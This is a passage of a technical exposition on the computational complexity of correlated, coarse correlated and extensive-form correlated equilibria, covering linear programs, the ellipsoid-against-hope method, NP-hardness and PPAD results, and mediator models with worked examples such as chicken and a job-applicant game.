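Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes such that no player can gain by disobeying their recommended action, if they know only that action and expect the others to obey theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so a recommendation carries no information about the other players' actions.

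### The linear program

Let $x_{ij}$ be the probability that the mediator picks row $i$ and column $j$. A row player who hears "row $i$" should not prefer row $k$, and a column player who hears "column $j$" should not prefer column $l$:

$$\sum_j x_{ij}\,(R_{ij} - R_{kj}) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij}\,(C_{ij} - C_{il}) \ge 0.$$

Strictly, a player who hears "row $i$" should weigh each column by its conditional probability, which is $x_{ij}$ divided by the total probability of row $i$. This total is the same in every term, so multiplying by it removes the division and leaves the constraints linear. Welfare, $\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(R_{ij} + C_{ij})$, is also linear, so maximising it under these constraints, with probabilities that are nonnegative and add up to 1, is a linear program. It has one variable per outcome and one constraint for each recommended action and alternative. With 100 actions per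 player, there are 10,000 variables and 19,800 constraints, which ordinary solvers can easily handle.

For chicken, let $a$ be the probability that both stop, $b$ that only the row driver stops, $c$ that only the column driver stops and $d$ that both go. The four constraints are:

| Driver hears | Alternative | Constraint | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row driver, "stop" | Go | $6a + 2b \ge 7a$ | $a \le 2b$ |
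| Row driver, "go" | Stop | $7c \ge 6c + 2d$ | $c \ge 2d$ |
| Column driver, "stop" | Go | $6a + 2c \ge 7a$ | $a \le 2c$ |
| Column driver, "go" | Stop | $7b \ge 6b + 2d$ | $b \ge 2d$ |

Adding the two constraints for "stop" gives $a \le b + c$, so $a$ is at most 1/2. Welfare is $12a + 9b + 9c$, which is at most $9 + 3a$ and therefore at most 10.5. The mediator's distribution above reaches this bound, so it is the best correlated equilibrium.

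### Why the best is as easy to find as any

If two distributions satisfy these constraints, so does their average, which the mediator can implement by tossing a coin to choose between them and keeping the result secret. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set, and the linear program describes it exactly. Solving the program without an objective gives some correlated equilibrium, and maximising welfare gives the best one. With one extra variable, the program can also maximise the payoff of the worst-off player.

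The Nash equilibria of the stag hunt do not form a convex set, because averaging the hunters' strategies in two of them makes each hunter toss a separate coin, which may not preserve the incentives. If a mediator instead tosses one coin and sends both hunters to the stag or both to the hares, neither has a reason to disobey, because averaging the probabilities of outcomes preserves the incentives. Restricting the program to Nash equilibria would require $x_{ij}$ to be the product of a probability for row $i$ and a probability for column $j$, and this condition is not linear.

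Conitzer and Sandholm's game shows how much that condition matters. For a formula with $n$ variables, a Nash equilibrium has welfare $2n-2$ only if the players use the literals of a satisfying assignment. If every clause has three different variables, a mediator can reach the same welfare whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The mediator sets each variable to true or false by a coin toss, then privately gives each player a random literal that is true under this assignment. The two literals never contradict each other, so each player gets $n-1$.

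A player gains by switching to a clause only if the other player's literal occurs in that clause with probability below $1/n$. Suppose a player is told "$x_1$" and considers a clause that contains "not $x_1$". The other player's literal belongs to one of the clause's two other variables with probability $2/n$, and half of the time it has the sign that occurs in the clause, so the probability is exactly $1/n$ and the player gains nothing. Switching to any other clause or action doesn't help either. The assignment may violate many clauses, but the players don't know which ones. The linear program returns $2n-2$ for all such formulas, so it doesn't help to decide satisfiability.

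Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the program also gives an upper bound on the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium. This bound is exact in the prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt, because no player would obey a recommendation to hunt stag. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game with an unsatisfiable formula, the bound is $2n-2$, but the only Nash equilibrium has welfare $2\varepsilon$.

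### What the mediator has to do

The mediator must know the payoffs, draw the outcome honestly and keep each recommendation private. If the drivers could hear both recommendations, each would go whenever both had heard "stop". With public announcements, every announced plan has to be a Nash equilibrium, so the mediator could only choose among the three Nash equilibria, and welfare could not exceed 28/3. A traffic light that gives green to one street at random is a public announcement of this kind. Its welfare is only 9, but it treats the drivers equally.

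Payments between the players can sometimes replace the mediator. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) lets each player promise to pay another for playing a prescribed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter who switches from stag to hare gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 4. If each promises the other a payment of 1 for hunting stag, neither gains by switching to hare, and neither wants to withdraw the promise and lose the other's help. The payments cancel, and welfare is 8 instead of 4.

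Liu and colleagues proved that such promises can support a welfare-maximising outcome in every polymatrix game, where a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an outcome with suitable payments. However, the algorithm searches for a point where small changes in strategy no longer raise welfare, and in the stag hunt "both hunt hare" is such a point. The outcome is also less stable, because a player might gain by changing both their promises and their action. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues reintroduce a mediator who makes both the promises and the actions binding.

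### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied a weaker requirement. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear a recommendation, and a player who refuses must choose one fixed action. For the row player, the constraints are

$$\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,(R_{ij} - R_{kj}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every row } k,$$

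and the column player's are similar. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies them, so the best coarse correlated equilibrium has at least as much welfare as the best correlated one.

In games with two actions per player, such as chicken, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide, because committing to one action changes what a player does only when the mediator recommends the other. They can differ with three actions. One example is rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and each player gets 1/2 after a draw. If the mediator always recommends the same random action to both players, each gets 1/2. A player who ignores the recommendations and always plays one action, such as rock, gets only (1/2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/6, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium with a welfare of 1. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock would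 switch to paper. Adding up the constraints that rule out such switches shows that a correlated equilibrium can produce a draw at most a third of the time, so its welfare is at most 1/3.

### Too many outcomes to list

A game with $n$ players and $m$ actions each has $m^n$ outcomes, and the linear program needs a variable for each outcome. With 30 players and two actions each, it has more than a billion variables but only 60 constraints besides those that make $x$ a probability distribution.

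The payoff table is just as unwieldy, so researchers study games with shorter descriptions:

- In a graphical game, the players are nodes of a network, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours.
- In a polymatrix game, 30 players with two actions each need at most 3,480 numbers.
- In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it.

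For these games, polynomial time means polynomial in the length of the short description. A polynomial-time method can't write down the probability of every outcome, so it has to return a distribution in compressed form.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, found a method that works for all three classes. It uses the dual of the linear program, which has few variables and many constraints. The dual gives a weight $y^p_{ij} \ge 0$ to each player $p$'s switch from action $i$ to action $j$. For an outcome $s$, let $u_p(s)$ be player $p$'s payoff and let $u_p(j, s_{-p})$ be their payoff after switching alone to $j$. The weighted gain from switching is

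$$G_y(s) = \sum_p \sum_j y^p_{s_p j}\,\big[u_p(j, s_{-p}) - u_p(s)\big].$$

In a correlated equilibrium, the average of $G_y$ is at most 0 for all weights $y$. So if some weights made $G_y(s)$ at least 1 for every outcome $s$, no correlated equilibrium would exist. Conversely, linear programming duality implies that if there are no such weights, a correlated equilibrium exists.

Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler showed that no such weights exist. Their argument treats $y^p_{ij}$ as the rate at which player $p$ moves from action $i$ to action $j$, and gives the player a mixed strategy for which the flow into each action equals the flow out of it. In chicken, if the rate from stop to go is 3 and the rate from go to stop is 1, the driver should stop a quarter of the time. Switching at these rates doesn't change how often the player takes each action, so if the other players act independently,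 it doesn't change the player's average payoff either. When all players use such strategies, the average of $G_y$ is therefore zero, so $G_y(s)$ can't be at least 1 for every $s$.

### Ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned this proof into an algorithm. They run Khachiyan's ellipsoid method on the dual, although they already know that it has no solution, and so call the procedure "ellipsoid against hope". It works as follows:

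1. Start with a large ball of possible weights and test its centre.
2. Compute the independent mixed strategies for which the average of $G_y$ is zero at the centre. Any solution of the dual would make this average at least 1, so the strategies give a linear condition that the centre violates.
3. Discard the part of the ball on the wrong side of this condition, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and test its centre in the same way.
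4. After a polynomial number of steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The collected conditions are then contradictory by themselves.
5. Solve the dual of this small contradictory system. The solution assigns a probability to each set of mixed strategies from step 2, and the resulting mixture is a correlated equilibrium.

To use this equilibrium, the mediator first draws one of the sets of mixed strategies and then draws each player's action independently from it.

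The method requires computing a player's expected payoff when everyone randomises independently. This is easy in a polymatrix game, because we can add up the expected payoffs against each opponent. In a graphical game we only have to go through the combinations of neighbours' actions. In a congestion game we can add one player at a time and, for each resource, keep track of the probability of each possible number of users.

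Papadimitriou and Roughgarden suspected that the method might fail if a player received the maximum of the payoffs from several two-player games instead of their sum. Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, showed that it still works. Dai sorts the possible payoffs and computes the probability that each is the highest. Suppose one opponent gives a player 5 or 1, and another gives 3 or 2, each with equal probability. The maximum is 5 with probability 1/2 and 3 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, so its expected value is 3.75. If the payoff is instead an arbitrary logical function of the separate results, computing its expectation can be NP-hard.

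Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, showed that rounding can prevent the original algorithm from returning an exact equilibrium, even in small games. Their example is a symmetric game with three players and two actions each. The only correlated equilibrium that the algorithm could build from symmetric strategies in this game has irrational probabilities. They soon withdrew the paper, apparently because they no longer thought the problem serious. The algorithm can still find an equilibrium to within any desired error.

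*Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) solved the problem by replacing the mixed strategies in step 2 with a single outcome. The algorithm goes through the players one by one and fixes an action for each that keeps the average of $G_y$ at or below zero. Such an action always exists because the average over all the player's actions is not positive. The final outcome gives one of the dual's original constraints, so no rounding is necessary. The equilibrium is also simpler. With 30 players and two actions each, it gives positive probability to at most 61 of the roughly one billion outcomes.

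### Maximising an adjusted welfare

This method finds some correlated equilibrium, and it doesn't extend directly to the best one. When welfare $w(s)$ is the objective, the dual looks for the weights $y$ and the smallest number $t$ such that

$$w(s) - G_y(s) \le t \quad \text{for every outcome } s.$$

We can think of the weights as prices. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, call the left side the deviation-adjusted social welfare. It subtracts a fine for every profitable switch and adds a bonus for every switch that would cost a player something. For any prices, the highest adjusted welfare of an outcome is an upper bound on the welfare of every correlated equilibrium, and with the right prices it equals the best equilibrium's welfare. In chicken, the right price is 3/4 for each driver's switch from stop to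 go:

| Outcome | Welfare | Adjustment | Adjusted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 12 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| One stops | 9 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| Both go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dual values also measure how much the incentive constraints reduce welfare. If each driver is willing to forgo a gain of up to ε, the best welfare rises by 3/4 × ε for each of the two constraints, to 10.5 + 1.5ε. At ε = 1, both drivers can always stop, which gives a welfare of 12.

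To run the ellipsoid method on this dual, we need to find an outcome whose adjusted welfare exceeds $t$ whenever one exists. Hart and Schmeidler's strategies no longer help, because they make the average of $G_y$ zero but don't constrain $w$, so we have to search for the outcome with the highest adjusted welfare. When $y = 0$, this means maximising welfare without incentive constraints, which is already NP-hard in many compactly described games.

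Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this to prove that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard too. For graphical games, they start from a logical formula and create one player for each variable and one for each clause. A variable's player chooses true or false and always gets 0. A clause's player chooses one of the clause's variables and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise. If the formula is satisfiable, some outcome gives every clause's player 1, and it is an equilibrium because nobody can do better. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one clause's player gets 0 in every outcome, so no distribution over outcomes can reach the same total. The unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the start produces a game whose best correlated equilibrium has welfare 3 instead of 4.

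Finding some equilibrium of this game is easy, since the variables' players can choose anything and the clauses' players can respond. The results for other classes are similar:

| Description of the game | Some correlated equilibrium | Best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Anonymous (only the number of others choosing each action matters) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
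| Graphical, on a tree-like network | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Polymatrix, on a tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Graphical, in general | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Polymatrix, in general | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Congestion | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Jiang and Leyton-Brown added the result for polymatrix games on trees. To maximise adjusted welfare in these games, we start at the leaves and work towards the root. For each action of a player, we record the highest adjusted welfare that the part of the tree below that player can contribute. For a given action of the player, the best choice in each branch doesn't depend on the other branches, so the method stays efficient even when a player has 20 neighbours. If each player has two actions, describing that player's payoffs as a graphical game would take more than two million numbers.

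The method also applies to the language game on a network, in which players want to match their friends' choice of P or Q. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding the game's best pure Nash equilibrium is NP-hard for most payoffs. With prices added, a match between two friends never contributes less than zero, and a mismatch never contributes more than zero. A minimum cut can therefore still find the outcome with the highest adjusted welfare, so we can compute the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In the seven-player example, the best correlated equilibrium has a welfare of 10.5, the same as the best pure Nash equilibrium. We can prove this with a price of 2 on the seventh player's switch from P to Q, which reduces the value of the best outcome from 11 to 10.5 and raises no other outcome above 10.5.

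Adjusting the payoffs to account for the incentive constraints can also make the search harder. In a congestion game, a player's payoff after switching depends on how crowded a different resource is, so the adjusted payoffs no longer have the form of a congestion game. Jiang and Leyton-Brown found a polynomial-time algorithm for the best coarse correlated equilibrium when each player uses a single resource, but left open the complexity of finding the best correlated equilibrium.

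Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, computed how much welfare is possible when players tolerate a given gain from deviating, as in the calculation for chicken. Their algorithm's running time is exponential only in the treewidth of the network of interactions, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. They also argued that this exponential dependence is unavoidable, but their argument assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of the ordinary hypothesis in October 2026 also disproved the strong one.

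### Beating the worst equilibrium

The best correlated equilibrium of a compactly described game is hard to find, and in general so is a reasonably good one. Barman and Ligett's *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has a coarse correlated equilibrium with more welfare than its worst one.

They start from a compactly described game with $n$ players in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any outcome has a welfare of at least $K$. They give each player an extra action, which we can call opting out, and change the payoffs:

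- If nobody opts out, the players share the welfare of the original outcome equally.
- If exactly one player opts out, that player gets $K/n$ and the others get 0.
- If several players opt out, each of them gets $\varepsilon/n$ and the others get 0, where $\varepsilon$ is at least $K/n$ but less than $K$.

Everyone opting out is an equilibrium with welfare $\varepsilon$, because nobody gains by returning. Every equilibrium has welfare at least $\varepsilon$, because a player who opts out always gets at least $\varepsilon/n$. If the original game has an outcome with a welfare of at least $K$, the best such outcome is an equilibrium of the new game, since a player who opts out alone gets only $K/n$.

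Conversely, suppose some coarse correlated equilibrium has a welfare above $\varepsilon$. Outcomes in which someone opts out have a welfare of at most $\varepsilon$, so the equilibrium must put positive probability on outcomes of the original game. In all other outcomes, opting out never hurts a player. So unless the original outcomes give each player at least $K/n$ on average, some player would gain by always opting out. At least one of these outcomes therefore has a welfare of $K$ or more. With ten players, $K = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the worst equilibrium has a welfare of 0.8, and it is NP-hard to decide whether a better one exists, even though a better one might have a welfare of 8 or more.

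The same proof works for correlated equilibria, for the payoff of the worst-off player and for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. It also covers potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from switching. These are usually among the easiest games to solve. Allowing small errors does not help much. With ten players, it is still hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium that has an error of 0.0005 and 10% more welfare than the worst exact one, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

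Barman and Ligett point out that just finding an equilibrium better than the worst can also be hard, even when a fast algorithm guarantees a fraction of the highest welfare. Adjusted welfare can be negative, and the usual methods for guaranteeing a fraction of the optimum don't work with negative values.

However, they found that an approximate maximum of the adjusted welfare is enough if we accept an approximate correlated equilibrium. In each round, their algorithm sets the weight of each switch according to how profitable the switch has been on average in the outcomes chosen so far, and gives welfare more weight if it has fallen short of its target. It then picks an outcome with nearly the highest adjusted welfare under these weights. For $n$ players with $m$ actions each and an error of ε, the number of rounds is proportional to $n^2m^4/\varepsilon^2$. A random choice among the selected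 outcomes is then an ε-correlated equilibrium whose welfare is within ε of the best.

The search in each round is feasible in aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. For example, a firm's profit may depend on its own output and its industry's total output. Barman and Ligett round the summary to a grid. For each possible rounded value, they add the players one at a time to find the best combination of actions that produces it. Without the rounding, even maximising welfare in such games is NP-hard.

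### When some correlated equilibrium is hard to find

All these results assume that each player can choose freely from a short list of actions. In a generalised game, the others' choices limit what a player may do, as when bidders have budgets and what each one spends depends on everyone's bids. Finding the best correlated equilibrium of such a game was already known to be NP-hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, proved that finding just one correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if an approximate one is enough and there are only two players. In these games the mediator's distribution affects which deviations are permitted, so the incentive constraints are no longer linear.

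A simplified version of their proof uses two players with the same list of actions. The column player's payoff table is $B$ and the row player's is $-B$. A rule requires the row player to use each action as often as the column player does overall. Let $h$ be this common distribution. A row player who ignores the mediator must still follow the rule, so their only alternative is to draw an action independently from $h$. The column player may switch to any mixed strategy $y$. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the row player therefore gets at least $-h^{T}Bh$ and the column player at least $h^{T}By$. Their payoffs add up to zero, so

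$$h^{T}Bh \ge h^{T}By \quad \text{for every } y.$$

This means $h$ is a best response to itself. For any two-player game, we can choose $B$ so that every such $h$ yields a Nash equilibrium of that game. The mediator's correlations cancel out of the calculation, and the rule has the same effect as requiring independent play.

Correlated equilibria also become hard to find when players have too many options to list. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete when each player chooses a point in a high-dimensional polytope. Their proof builds on an imitation game with a function $f$, in which the first player tries to match the second player's point and the second tries to match $f$ of the first player's point. In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, the first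 player's point is a fixed point of $f$. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator may recommend several points, but each must be an average of values of $f$ at the recommended points. They showed that finding a set of polynomially many points with this property is as hard as finding a fixed point.

Restricting the recommendations themselves can have a similar effect. In the best correlated equilibrium of chicken, a driver who hears "go" expects 7 and one who hears "stop" expects only 14/3. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated equilibria in which every recommendation gives a player the same expected payoff, because these are useful for solving games with several moves. In chicken, only the three Nash equilibria have this property, since the equilibrium constraints give a driver who hears "stop" at most 14/3 and one who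 hears "go" at least 14/3. For a fixed number of players, one can find an approximate equilibrium of this kind by trying a grid of possible payoffs and solving a linear program for each. In polymatrix games with many players, the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player has only two actions and the permitted error is a fixed constant.

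## Finding the best equilibrium of a game with several moves

In the games so far, all players choose once and at the same time. In poker, bargaining and most board games, players take turns and gain information as they play. Such a game also has a payoff table, so the methods of the previous sections apply in principle, but the table can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

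### Game trees

A game tree, or extensive-form game, starts at a root and branches at every move. At each node, either a player chooses a branch or the branch is drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Each leaf lists the players' payoffs. An information set is a group of nodes that the player acting there can't tell apart.

In a small card game, chance deals player 1 a high or a low card with equal probability. Player 1 looks at the card and either folds, which loses 1 to player 2, or bets. After a bet, player 2, who can't see the card, either folds, which loses 1 to player 1, or calls. After a call, player 1 wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one. The game tree has six leaves. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each card. Player 2 has only one, which contains the two nodes that follow a bet, one for each card.

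To turn a tree into a payoff table, we need a row or column for each of a player's complete plans. A complete plan specifies an action at every one of that player's information sets. Player 1 has four plans here. With 50 different cards, the tree would have 150 leaves, but player 1 would have $2^{50}$ plans, more than $10^{15}$.

We assume that every player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did earlier. A bridge partnership treated as one player does not have perfect recall, because the partner who acts second can't see the cards the first partner used to decide.

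### The sequence form

Most of a complete plan is irrelevant to any one leaf. In the sequence form, proposed by von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, we describe a strategy by giving a weight to each sequence of the player's own moves. If a player bets with probability 1/3 and would later raise with probability 1/2, the sequence "bet, raise" has weight 1/6. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

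- The empty sequence has weight 1.
- At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from there add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there.

Both conditions are linear. Perfect recall ensures that only one sequence of the player's moves leads to each information set. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of chance's probabilities and one weight for each player. With two players, the expected payoff is therefore linear in each player's weights, just as it is in each player's probabilities when the game is written as a table.

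For the card game, let $h$ and $l$ be the weights of betting with a high and a low card, and let $u$ be what player 1 can be sure to gain from the hands in which they bet. The linear program is to maximise

$$u - \tfrac12(1-h) - \tfrac12(1-l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \le h - l, \qquad u \le \tfrac12 h + \tfrac12 l,$$

with $h$ and $l$ between 0 and 1. The first constraint covers a player 2 who calls and the second a player 2 who folds. The solution is $h = 1$ and $l = 1/3$. Player 1 always bets a high card, bluffs with a low card one time in three, and wins 1/3 on average. With 50 cards, the program has 51 variables instead of more than $10^{15}$. The same method solves every two-player zero-sum tree with a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the tree.

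### When the mediator speaks

In a tree, the definition of a correlated equilibrium has to specify when the mediator speaks and when the players may deviate. The difference can be large, as an example from von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, shows. Chance makes a job applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which, and sends an eager or a generic letter. The company sees only the letter and accepts or rejects. The payoffs don't depend on the letter, and the applicant's comes first:

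| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator gives each player a complete plan before the game starts. The applicant's plan names a letter for each type, and the applicant sees both. If, given this plan, one letter is more likely to succeed than the other, an applicant of either type would send it. The company must therefore accept both types with the same overall probability, $q$. Its average payoff is 5 when it accepts and 6 when it rejects, so its expected payoff is $6 - q$. Since it could get 6 by always rejecting, $q$ must be zero, and every NFCE has a welfare of 6.

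In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), the mediator recommends each move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. Suppose the mediator secretly picks one of the two letters by a coin toss and advises the company to accept only that letter. It tells a strong applicant to send that letter and a weak applicant to send a random one. A weak applicant never learns which letter a strong one would have been told to send, so either letter succeeds half of the time. A company told to accept faces a strong applicant with probability 2/3, so it expects 20/3 from accepting, which is more than the 6 it gets from rejecting. Nobody gains by disobeying. Welfare is 10, the highest possible, because accepting a strong applicant is worth 14 in total and every other result is worth 6.

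Each of these equilibria also has a coarse version:

| Equilibrium | When a player hears recommendations | When a player may deviate |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | all before the game | after hearing the whole plan |
| EFCE | at each decision | after hearing that recommendation |
| Extensive-form coarse (EFCCE) | at each decision | before hearing that recommendation |
| Normal-form coarse (NFCCE) | after agreeing to obey | only before the game |

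Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, and every equilibrium in this table also meets the requirements of the rows below it. The best welfare therefore never falls from one row to the next.

### Some equilibrium and the best one

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, compare the any-equilibrium problem with the threshold version of the best-equilibrium problem. With two later results on the NFCE, the comparison is as follows:

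| Equilibrium | Finding some equilibrium | Best, two players and no chance moves | Best, many players and chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete for two players, FixP-complete for more | NP-complete | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| NFCE | in PPAD | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| EFCE | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| EFCCE and NFCCE | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |

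FixP is the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. It includes PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted the "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm to find an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) in polynomial time. As with compactly described games, this method doesn't let us choose which equilibrium it finds.

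### A mediator who must forget

A game in which two players always get the same payoff shows why the best EFCE is hard to find. Chance picks a clause of a logical formula and one of the variables in it. Player 1 sees only the clause and names one of its literals. Player 2 then sees only the variable and sets it to true or false. Both players get 0 if player 2's value makes player 1's literal false, and 1 otherwise.

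Player 2's plan assigns a value to every variable. The players are certain to win only if, for each clause, player 1 names a literal that is true under this assignment, so the best welfare is 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the first section, chance picks one of nine pairs of clause and variable. Every pair of plans loses on at least one of them, so if all nine are equally likely, the best welfare is 16/9. The best welfare is the same for all four kinds of correlated equilibrium, because players with identical payoffs have no reason to deviate from the best pair of plans.

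In an EFCE, the mediator's recommendation at one player's information set can't depend on what it has learned about the other players during the game. If the mediator could remember player 1's literal, it would tell player 2 to make that literal true, and both players would always win, whatever the formula. But that recommendation would give player 2 information about player 1's clause that player 2 isn't supposed to have.

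*Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating the mediator as an extra player whose moves are recommendations. The best equilibrium is then the mediator's best strategy, subject to the other players' incentives. Like the bridge partnership, the mediator has imperfect recall. Describing such a player's strategies in sequence form may take exponentially many linear constraints unless P equals NP.

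### Letting the mediator remember

Two other kinds of equilibrium let players send messages to the mediator, who remembers them all and can use what one player reports when advising another. In a communication equilibrium, the players may lie. In a certification equilibrium, they can prove some of their claims. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to find the best equilibrium of either kind in polynomial time:

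1. It is enough to consider mediators to whom the players report everything honestly and whose advice they follow. Any other arrangement has an equivalent of this form.
2. Build a larger tree in which the mediator is a player. The tree must include possible lies, to check that they don't pay, but it only needs to let one player deviate at a time. If a message contradicts what the same player said before, the mediator can treat it as silence. The number of nodes is then at most proportional to the number of nodes in the original tree times the number of sequences.
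3. The mediator now has perfect recall, so the sequence form describes its strategies with few linear constraints. The other players' honest strategies are fixed, so welfare is linear in the mediator's weights.
4. Finding a player's most profitable deviation is also a linear program. Replacing it by its dual turns the whole problem into a single linear program.

For certification equilibria, the method also requires that a player who can pretend to be in a situation can send every message they could send if they were really in it.

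The program is smallest for full-certification equilibria, in which players can't lie but may stay silent. If the original tree has 10,000 nodes, two actions per node and a depth of 20, the larger tree has at most 400,000 nodes, up to a constant factor.

The ability to lie can matter as much as the mediator's memory. In the job game, the results are:

| Equilibrium | What the mediator can use when advising a player | Can the applicant lie? | Best welfare |
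|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE | only its exchanges with that player | no | 10 |
| Communication | everything | yes | 6 |
| Full certification | everything | no | 10 |

In a communication equilibrium, a weak applicant can claim to be strong and then act exactly like a strong one. The company must then accept both types equally often, so it always rejects, by the same argument as for the NFCE. With full certification, the mediator learns the applicant's type and tells the company to accept only strong applicants. The company then gets 8 and the applicant 2, compared with 6.5 and 3.5 in the EFCE above.

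A mediator who remembers everything can ignore part of it, so the best full-certification equilibrium has at least as much welfare as the best EFCE. The linear program for the best full-certification equilibrium therefore gives an upper bound on the welfare of the best EFCE.

Zhang and Sandholm argue that many applications of correlated equilibrium should use communication or certification equilibria instead. A ride-sharing company, for instance, has no reason to forget what one driver reported when it advises another. But these equilibria require the mediator to stay in contact with the players throughout the game. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues defend the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) for cases where such contact is unnecessary or unwanted, such as a traffic coordinator who gives self-driving cars complete routes before they leave.

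### Trees that remain easy

The formula game depends on chance showing different things to the two players. Von Stengel and Forges showed that all the EFCEs of a two-player tree without chance moves can be described with a polynomial number of linear constraints. Their program has a variable for a pair of sequences, one for each player, only if the last information sets in the two sequences lie on a common path through the tree. Every solution then corresponds to a distribution over complete plans that a mediator could use, but when a tree has private chance moves, some solutions do not.

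*Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm, 2020) extends this method to two-player games in which everyone sees the chance moves. For example, if chance publicly announces a clause and a variable, the players can coordinate on each combination separately and no longer need a single consistent assignment. But a third player's moves can have the same effect as private chance moves, and the problem is NP-hard for three players even without chance moves.

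For other trees, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the players' information is private with a number $k$. With at most $b$ actions per node and a depth of $d$, their linear programs have the following sizes, apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the tree:

| Equilibrium | Size of the program | With $b = 2$, $d = 10$ and $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| EFCE | $(bd)^k$ | 3,200,000 |
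| EFCCE | $(b + d - 1)^k$ | 161,051 |
| NFCCE | $(b + 1)^k$ | 243 |

For large $k$, another method starts with a few plans and repeatedly adds plans that can improve the result. It has no good worst-case guarantee, but it was faster than an earlier method of the same type in almost all the test games, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

Weakening the incentive constraints doesn't always make the problem easier. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium, a player who disobeys at one information set must follow the recommendations at all the others. Cheval and colleagues proved that finding the best such equilibrium is NP-complete even with two players and no chance moves. In their game, one player can challenge a clause of a formula and must then name a literal in it. The challenger gains if the other player has made that literal false. If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend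 a true literal for every clause. A player who disobeys by making a challenge must still name the recommended literal, and so gains nothing by challenging.

### Seeing the whole plan in advance

Solving a tree backwards from its last moves can fail for an NFCE. In the example of the two friends who want to go out together, the concert gives them 2 and 1 and the film gives them 1 and 2. Anagnostides and colleagues add an earlier move, in which the first friend can stay at home for a payoff of 5/4. If a mediator chooses between the concert and the film by a fair coin, going out gives this friend 3/2 on average, which is more than 5/4. But in an NFCE the friend sees the whole plan before leaving, and does better by staying at home if the plan is the film. In an EFCE, the mediator can wait until the friend has gone out to announce the result.

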